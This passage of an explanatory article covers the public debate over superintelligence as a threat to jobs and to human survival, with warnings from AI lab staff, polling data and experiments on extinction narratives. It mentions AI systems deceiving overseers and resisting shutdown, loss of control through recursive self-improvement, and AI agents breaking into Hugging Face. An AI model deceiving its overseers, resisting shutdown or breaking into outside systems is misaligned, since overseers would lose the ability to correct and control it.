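# Superintelligence as a threat to jobs and to human survival: the public debate, and how to judge a danger with no accident record

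## The two warnings and the missing accident record

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has demonstrated one, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Two warnings dominate the public debate about whether they should. The first is that superintelligence will end most paid work, and the second is that it could cause human extinction.

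People warn that superintelligence threatens jobs and human survival. It does not exist yet, so there is no accident record for judging either warning. An insurer, by contrast, can judge how dangerous a road is by counting the crashes on it.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, is a lower bar than superintelligence, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023), three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of 2023's largest corporations.

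Neither term has a test, and Outlook India noted in *Beyond Human Intelligence* that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. Current systems solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. Two people can therefore look at the same system and honestly disagree about how far off superintelligence is, depending on whether they look at its best work or its worst.

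Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction but also any permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, even if people go on living. Speakers switch between the two. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Permanent loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe, no matter who survives. The death of most people would be horrifying, but it would not be extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which carried his remark, described "doom" as a catch-all that covers people who use AI to make biological weapons or cripple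 infrastructure, as well as AI systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown.

A probability can reflect either randomness or ignorance. Before someone rolls a fair die, the chance of a six is one in six, and studying past rolls won't help anyone predict the result. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. If someone has already rolled the die and put a cup over it, the result is fixed, and a stranger says "one in six" only because they haven't looked. This is epistemic uncertainty, and lifting the cup removes it. The two are easy to confuse because the probability is the same in both cases.

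### What each warning claims

The jobs warning comes in large part from companies that sell the technology. In a November 2025 blog post reported by Rediff (2025), OpenAI wrote that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change. This contract is presumably the arrangement under which most adults get their income by working. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described a harsher version. In *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*, Zuckerberg (2025) wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He named nobody, and his account deserves some skepticism because he was describing his competitors' plans.

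This warning differs from older worries about machines because of how superintelligence is defined. A loom or a spreadsheet takes over particular tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. Zuckerberg appealed to that history in the same letter, writing that two centuries ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and that technology freed most of them for other things. But if a machine does nearly every intellectual task better than the best human, it is much less obvious what work people would move to. They might still find paid work, depending on costs, on what machines can't do physically, and on what customers want from a person. In August 2026 Zuckerberg argued that "invention, not automation" would be superintelligence's greatest contribution. Platformer answered that for businesses the two go together, and that the net effect on jobs is uncertain.

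The best-known organisation warning of extinction is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for over two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicted "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The institute's researchers did not rule out such AI within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

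The argument starts from the premise that AI research is itself an intellectual task. An AI system good at it could help design a better successor, which could then design a better one, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It might happen faster than people can study the new systems, and no one yet knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than its makers will pursue the aims they intended. If its aims differ from theirs, they may be unable to stop or correct it. Every step is open to dispute, and many people reject the premise outright. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies with the people who own the software.

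### From Keynes and Good to a public campaign

Both ideas are much older than the companies. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "technological unemployment" to job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it was a temporary phase on the way to a fifteen-hour working week. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design even better machines, so Good expected an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

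For decades these were topics for specialists, until the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023. Its signatories asked governments and the public to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which made it easy to sign but also means that no later event could show it to be wrong.

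The jobs warning drew wide public attention two years later. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (which makes the AI system Claude), told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then a little above 4%. Amodei benefits if people believe his product is powerful, but he named a group of workers, a quantity and a deadline, so anyone can check his prediction.

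In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, put the two warnings into one document. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Their stated concerns ranged from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

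### The warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said he heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private and choose softer words for the press. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

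Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

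Almost nothing in the post was new. Fortune (2026), in a separate article on why the post spread, counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same. This post reached more people, and the political mood had changed. The size of its audience is therefore evidence about the public, but it doesn't strengthen the case that Coxon is right. Coxon also told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). That is a decent answer to the charge of marketing, but it only supports his sincerity, and sincere people have often been wrong about technology, in both directions.

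Within a day Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* stresses that this figure was Hubinger's own, not the company's. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. NDTV also reported that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, which many retellings left out. He fears a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

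A figure like "more than 10%" can express uncertainty about which of two situations we are in. Suppose a researcher believes that alignment is either a problem ordinary engineering can solve or one nobody can solve in time. If she gives the hard version a one-in-ten chance of being true, and thinks everyone dies if it is, she will put the risk at 10%. But she also believes the real chance is close to zero or close to certainty, and she can't tell which, just as someone can't tell how a die has landed while it is under a cup. The passengers of an airline that loses one flight in ten also face a 10% risk, but theirs is a matter of randomness, and the figure comes from counting crashes.

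Axios drew the same contrast between researchers and the public. Among researchers, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while hardly anyone else would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The public has a point, since a passenger has no reason to feel safer because the engineer's 10% reflects ignorance. But if the figure does reflect ignorance, research can help reduce it, and the figure itself is less reliable because no record of past cases supports it. Other well-known people have given figures that vary widely.

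Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, followed on 22 November. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, adding that what humanity did over the next year would matter greatly. He was responding to an announcement days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. Common Dreams called the proof unverified, and *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) described it as still under scrutiny. But according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, the proof had passed several computer-based checks, and *Scientific American* had reported that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid.

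Wang built his argument on the Riemann Hypothesis, which may be the most demanding intellectual problem people have ever set themselves. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as calling AI research "much less intellectually demanding". He concluded that AI systems will probably automate AI research and then improve themselves. In his view, the remaining gaps in other fields are in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer in intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

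Wang's argument is weakest where it generalizes from one proof to every field. Mathematicians can check a proof on paper or by computer, but a new drug has to go through trials in patients, which take years however clever its designer is. So "experimentation" may be a much bigger gap than it appears in Wang's list. His inference about AI research is stronger, because much of that work happens on computers, where a system can run and score its own experiments, though computing power still limits how many.

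Wang's conclusion also differed from Coxon's. He attacked what he called lazy thinking in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only open question. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported that he rejected a "handover" of society to AI. He also asked the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. In a follow-up post, Wang pointed to Meta's record, including a months-long delay to the launch of its Muse model.

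On 30 November the heads of two rival companies went further than Wang had. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, and that it had put off the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* pointed out that he had himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to humans. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarised the accompanying post. In it, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip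 beyond human control, so their warning of existential catastrophe does not depend on a hostile machine.

The people giving these warnings have worked at one another's companies and look at much the same results, so five warnings from them are much weaker evidence than five independent measurements. Still, the warnings make it hard to claim that only outsiders and cranks are worried.

### Why the usual way of learning fails

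Engineers made flying safe largely by studying crashes. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean, put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank, and pressurised it repeatedly until it split. The cause was metal fatigue, and later designers allowed for it. Drug safety improved in a similar way. Doctors in the late 1950s prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs before two physicians traced the pattern in 1961. The United States tightened its drug law the next year, and Britain later set up a scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects.

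Both stories are terrible, but both depend on the damage being small enough for others to investigate and on the next aircraft or drug resembling the last. Human extinction fails the first condition because it would leave no one to investigate or try again. Superintelligence may not meet the second, because no one has ever observed one and the systems people can observe may be poor stand-ins for it. According to Outlook India, the International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that current systems lack the ability to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown to the degree that loss of control would require. Their clean record is therefore weak evidence about how systems with those abilities would behave.

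AI incidents have now occurred, but none was a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cited one at the software company Hugging Face as a sign that risks need not begin with malicious humans. An entry in the AI incident monitor, a database maintained by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shows how thin the record is. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), lists Coxon's resignation itself under incidents and hazards, although a resignation is not an accident.

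Job loss is a different kind of threat because it would arrive in stages, probably in some occupations and at some levels of seniority before others. Statistical agencies already interview households about work every month, so economists could track the losses as they happened, argue about the cause and revise their views. Much of the harm would also be reversible, even if a society responded badly at first. Employers can rehire, governments can tax and pay benefits, and workers can retrain, although people who lose a job in mid-career often earn less for years afterwards.

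Amodei's forecast can be checked against unemployment figures. If unemployment is still near 4% in May 2030, he was wrong. If it has climbed past 10%, that would support his forecast, and the figures before then will give some indication of the outcome. Hubinger's estimate is harder to test. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to two views, that the chance of extinction within the decade is 10% and that it is 0.1%. Surviving the decade has a probability of 90% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so if humanity survives, her confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to about 47%. She would learn very little from ten years of survival, and she would not be alive to use the only stronger evidence, which is extinction.

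The contrast between the two warnings has limits. Gradual arrival helps only if someone responds between the stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Monthly labour statistics are not much use to a government that needs three years to pass a law. The full version of the jobs warning, in which most paid work disappears, is also as unprecedented as extinction, and people can observe only its beginning.

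Both warnings also start with the automation of AI research. AI research is paid work, and automating it would set off recursive self-improvement. According to Business Standard, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. An economist can read this speed-up as early data on one small, well-paid occupation, while someone who shares Hubinger's fear can see it as one of the few steps towards extinction that anyone could measure in advance.

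## What opinion polls show about fear of job loss and extinction

Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience, but its view count doesn't measure what viewers thought of it. Pollsters measure opinion by questioning a sample of people who match the whole population on traits such as age, sex and region. In a sample of one to three thousand people, chance usually shifts the result by no more than two to four percentage points from what the whole population would have answered to the same question. Changing the question can shift the result much more. Between October 2025 and October 2026, American pollsters published figures for fear of extinction from AI ranging from 27% to 73%.

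### How the question moves the extinction figure

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure of the three polls, with 73% of American adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the lowest figure, with 27% of voters saying AI was likely to cause human extinction.

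Two more polls fall in between. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll commissioned by Politico, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
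| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
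| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Whether a poll asks if people are concerned about extinction or think it likely makes a large difference. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone can sensibly be concerned, just as she would be about a 2% chance that her plane will crash, but she can't sensibly call it likely. Quinnipiac's question is also broader than one about extinction, because something can threaten survival without ending it. The polling firm YouGov asks more strictly about concern that AI will cause the end of the human race. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026, so even the figure for liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's for all adults. Quinnipiac polls by telephone and YouGov polls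 online, which may explain some of that gap.

Adding a condition to a poll question, like using a soft verb, can make it easier to agree with. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone who fully expects proper safeguards can agree with that. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, as its October 2025 statement showed, so its wording is worth reading with some care.

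Headline figures also depend on which answers count as concern. In the summer of 2025 the pollster Verasight offered 1,509 adults four levels of concern about AI dominating humans. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* counts three of the four as concerned and reports 69%. Counting only the "very" and "extremely" concerned would have given 41%. Politico's answers could likewise support a headline of 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on how far down the scale one counts.

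The Argument polled registered voters and the others polled all adults, but this can't explain much of the difference. If two in three American adults are registered, The Argument's 27% amounts to 18% of all adults. Even if every unregistered adult called extinction likely, the total would be 51%, still below Yahoo/YouGov's 53%.

Timing doesn't explain the spread either, so most of it must come from the wording and the scale. In order of date, the three headline figures are 53%, 27% and 73%, so opinion would have had to halve in seven months and then nearly triple in four. When Quinnipiac repeated a question about jobs, the result moved 14 points in eleven months, which is a big shift by polling standards.

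Fear of AI looks smaller when people have to weigh it against other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Across several Western countries, YouGov found that only 9% to 16% included robots or AI in their three.

The stricter questions produced fairly similar results. In The Argument's poll, 27% chose "likely"; in ABC's, 33% chose "high risk"; and in Politico's, 37% chose one of the top two answers. It seems that about three in ten Americans see extinction by AI as a serious prospect, and that a larger group is uneasy about the possibility but doesn't expect it to happen.

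### Jobs compared with extinction

ABC's poll offers the best comparison of the two fears because it used one scale for both. It found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction and 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. (The jobs figure combines "high" and "very high", according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of the poll.) Majorities in every age, party and income group saw a high risk to jobs. Fear of extinction was more partisan, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans calling the risk high.

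Poll results on job loss also vary much less than those on extinction. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults about the next 20 years, and 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs while 5% expected more. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of 1,397 adults expected fewer jobs. About a week later, YouGov (2026) found 64% among 1,099 adults, with 18% unsure. The three polls worded the question differently, yet their results fall within seven points of one another, whereas the extinction figures spread over 46. People have seen employers cut jobs before, so they probably have roughly the same thing in mind when they answer.

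But the comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a mild version of the jobs warning, "fewer jobs," against extinction, the most extreme version of the warning about human survival. A person can expect fewer jobs without believing that superintelligence will end most paid work. If pollsters asked whether AI would eliminate nearly all jobs, job loss's lead over extinction might shrink a good deal.

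More people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs nationally than worry about their own. In YouGov's poll, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, 41% of workers expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Quinnipiac found a wider gap in March, with 70% expecting fewer jobs overall and 30% of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 41% of workers worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced. Annenberg and YouGov probably got higher figures than Quinnipiac partly because their questions included reduced hours, which can happen without a job becoming obsolete.

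Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. She may be right, but expecting fewer jobs overall while feeling secure in your own isn't necessarily a mistake. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would still be right to think theirs was safe. Many of the losses could also fall on people who don't have a job yet. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the youngest generation was the most pessimistic, with 81% of those born from 1997 onwards expecting fewer job opportunities.

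The annual survey of fears by Chapman University in California, sent out in spring 2026, shows a similar pattern. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears and AI hurting the economy seventh, while AI replacing people at work ranked lower in the top 25.

When people judge AI as a whole, they still separate society's prospects from their own, even though extinction would kill them along with everyone else. In ABC's poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, against 34.7% for the average American.

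### Why fear of extinction rarely decides votes

The Argument, an online magazine, also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both called extinction likely and named AI. Most of the voters who named AI therefore probably had some other reason.

The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a voter limited to two choices has to leave out a lot that matters to her. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey that found 53% calling the destruction of humanity likely, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries. Affording groceries is an immediate problem, whereas The Argument's question about extinction gave no time frame.

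Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the gap exists because the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. Jain compares it to abortion. Americans disliked the idea of ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. He and Yank-Jacobs also found that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, which they describe as the two already most exposed to AI. This fits their explanation, but it is evidence only about jobs. The explanation is worrying when applied to extinction, because there may be no early stage that voters can feel.

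Voters may also doubt that voting would help. In ABC's October poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. It quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control AI's future.

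None of these pollsters asked voters to rank job loss against extinction as a voting issue. AP-NORC came closest, finding that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. So jobs lead by two to one when people judge how high the risk is, but that lead disappears when they judge what the government should do. This is reasonable if people consider how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A low ranking in The Argument's poll is therefore compatible with strong support for action.

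AI became an election issue in the autumn of 2026, mostly through data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. An ABC poll found that 72% of respondents opposed a new one in their own community. In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents most often chose electricity costs from the three reasons offered. Politicians can win votes on electricity costs while the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous stays open.

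### Whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in September. These events might have changed minds. Politico's poll began five days after Coxon's post, and on 18 September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both polls were taken during heavy news coverage, but neither can show a change in opinion because each measured it only once. As Our World in Data points out, comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

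Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the summer of 2026. The share of respondents who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. The large rise came before the summer, and the change since March is within the margin of error. This is only a partial test of whether fear of AI changed over the summer, because someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing her mind about AI in daily life.

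YouGov asked more directly about extinction in April 2023, when 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. MarketingProfs reported that the figure had fallen to 36% by late 2024. It rose again during 2025, while YouGov (2025) noted that fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry over the same months, so the two fears don't simply rise and fall together. In the 2026 poll, the shares of liberals and conservatives who were concerned were both above the 2024 average. Concern has clearly grown since 2024, but the two polls are well over a year apart, so nobody can attribute the rise to a single summer.

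The same series shows opinion dividing along political lines. From 2023 to 2026, concern among liberals rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. One possible reason is that President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and people often judge unfamiliar subjects by what politicians they trust or distrust say about them. The change could also have other causes, such as liberals' growing dislike of technology companies.

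Fear for jobs had already risen before July 2026. The share of people who expect fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026 in Pew's polls, and from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in Quinnipiac's. Over the same eleven months, the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew's broadest question asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who do jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in mid-2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. These results fit a slow rise in worry better than a sudden shock in the summer of 2026.

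### Polls outside the United States

Polls in other countries are less specific about extinction, but they show similar unease. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026, and 41% said they were afraid of AI, while 24% thought it positive for humanity. The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, found in *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) that 64% of Australians thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% when it asked the same question in 2024.

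Australians also seem to care more about work than about AI itself. In a January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults (Minderoo, 2026), 83% said the future of employment was very or moderately important to them personally, and 68% said the same of artificial intelligence.

In the most recent poll, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, the firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified. The share who considered them justified rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. In ABC's American poll, younger people were more pessimistic, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with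 53% of those aged 40 and over. The two polls asked such different questions that they can't show whether opinion differs between the countries.

### How firmly people hold these fears

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. According to Android Central (2025), 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have said both. Someone could consistently hold both views, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, and a person can call two incompatible outcomes "somewhat likely". But the overlap suggests that many people reacted to each statement separately and had no settled view of the future.

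Most Americans don't expect anything like superintelligence soon. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 28% thought that in a decade AI would be better than professionals at scientific research, and 14% thought it would be better at running a business. So someone who fears extinction from AI doesn't necessarily accept the argument about recursive self-improvement, and may have a different danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

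Support for a policy also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. When Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac's September poll offered four options; 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The effect is clearer in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Among 1,007 likely voters polled in June, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without AI rules, but only 38% would ban it if the alternative came with safeguards. The randomised studies in the next section test more directly how much a message can change people's views.

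Even a fear that many people hold firmly could be mistaken. Politico found that about half of Americans believe AI leaders are sincere when they warn that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% think the warnings are marketing. Most people can't examine the systems themselves and know of the danger mainly through warnings like these, so their agreement adds very little evidence that the warnings are true.

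## Experiments on how warnings change minds

To test whether a warning causes fear, which a poll alone can't show, researchers show a message to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. One of the largest such projects on AI tested the complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes.

### The charges of distraction and marketing

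In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and seriously discuss actual risks instead. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collected several complaints about warnings of AI catastrophe. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use it to look safety-minded while they neglect harms they are causing now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called it a diversion by people who had invested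 heavily in AI companies. A writer at Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with a present one.

Critics often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that warnings of extinction make individuals care less about present harms such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. The second is that the warnings lead governments and funders to neglect those harms. The third is that the warnings are false because the people giving them stand to profit. Any of these could be true without the others, and so far researchers have run good experiments only on how the warnings affect individuals.

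### Whether people stop caring about present harms

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

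Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

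Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question confused how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. The June survey included all three questions.

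The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance, so the table gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
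|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
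| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Only one of the seven ratings of immediate harm fell, so the headlines showed little sign of distracting people from it. In February they raised concern about immediate harm, perhaps because bad news about AI in one area made people more suspicious of it in general.

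The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, too close to the significance threshold to dismiss the result. But the larger June experiment used the same question and found a small rise. Judging by its p-value, that result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. Any distraction effect is therefore probably small.

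Hoes is also unlikely to have exaggerated this result in favour of those who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains that she announced it by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom".

The experiments are limited because participants answered straight after reading a handful of headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. They could also rate every danger highly without having to rank one above another. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

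### Whether institutions lose focus

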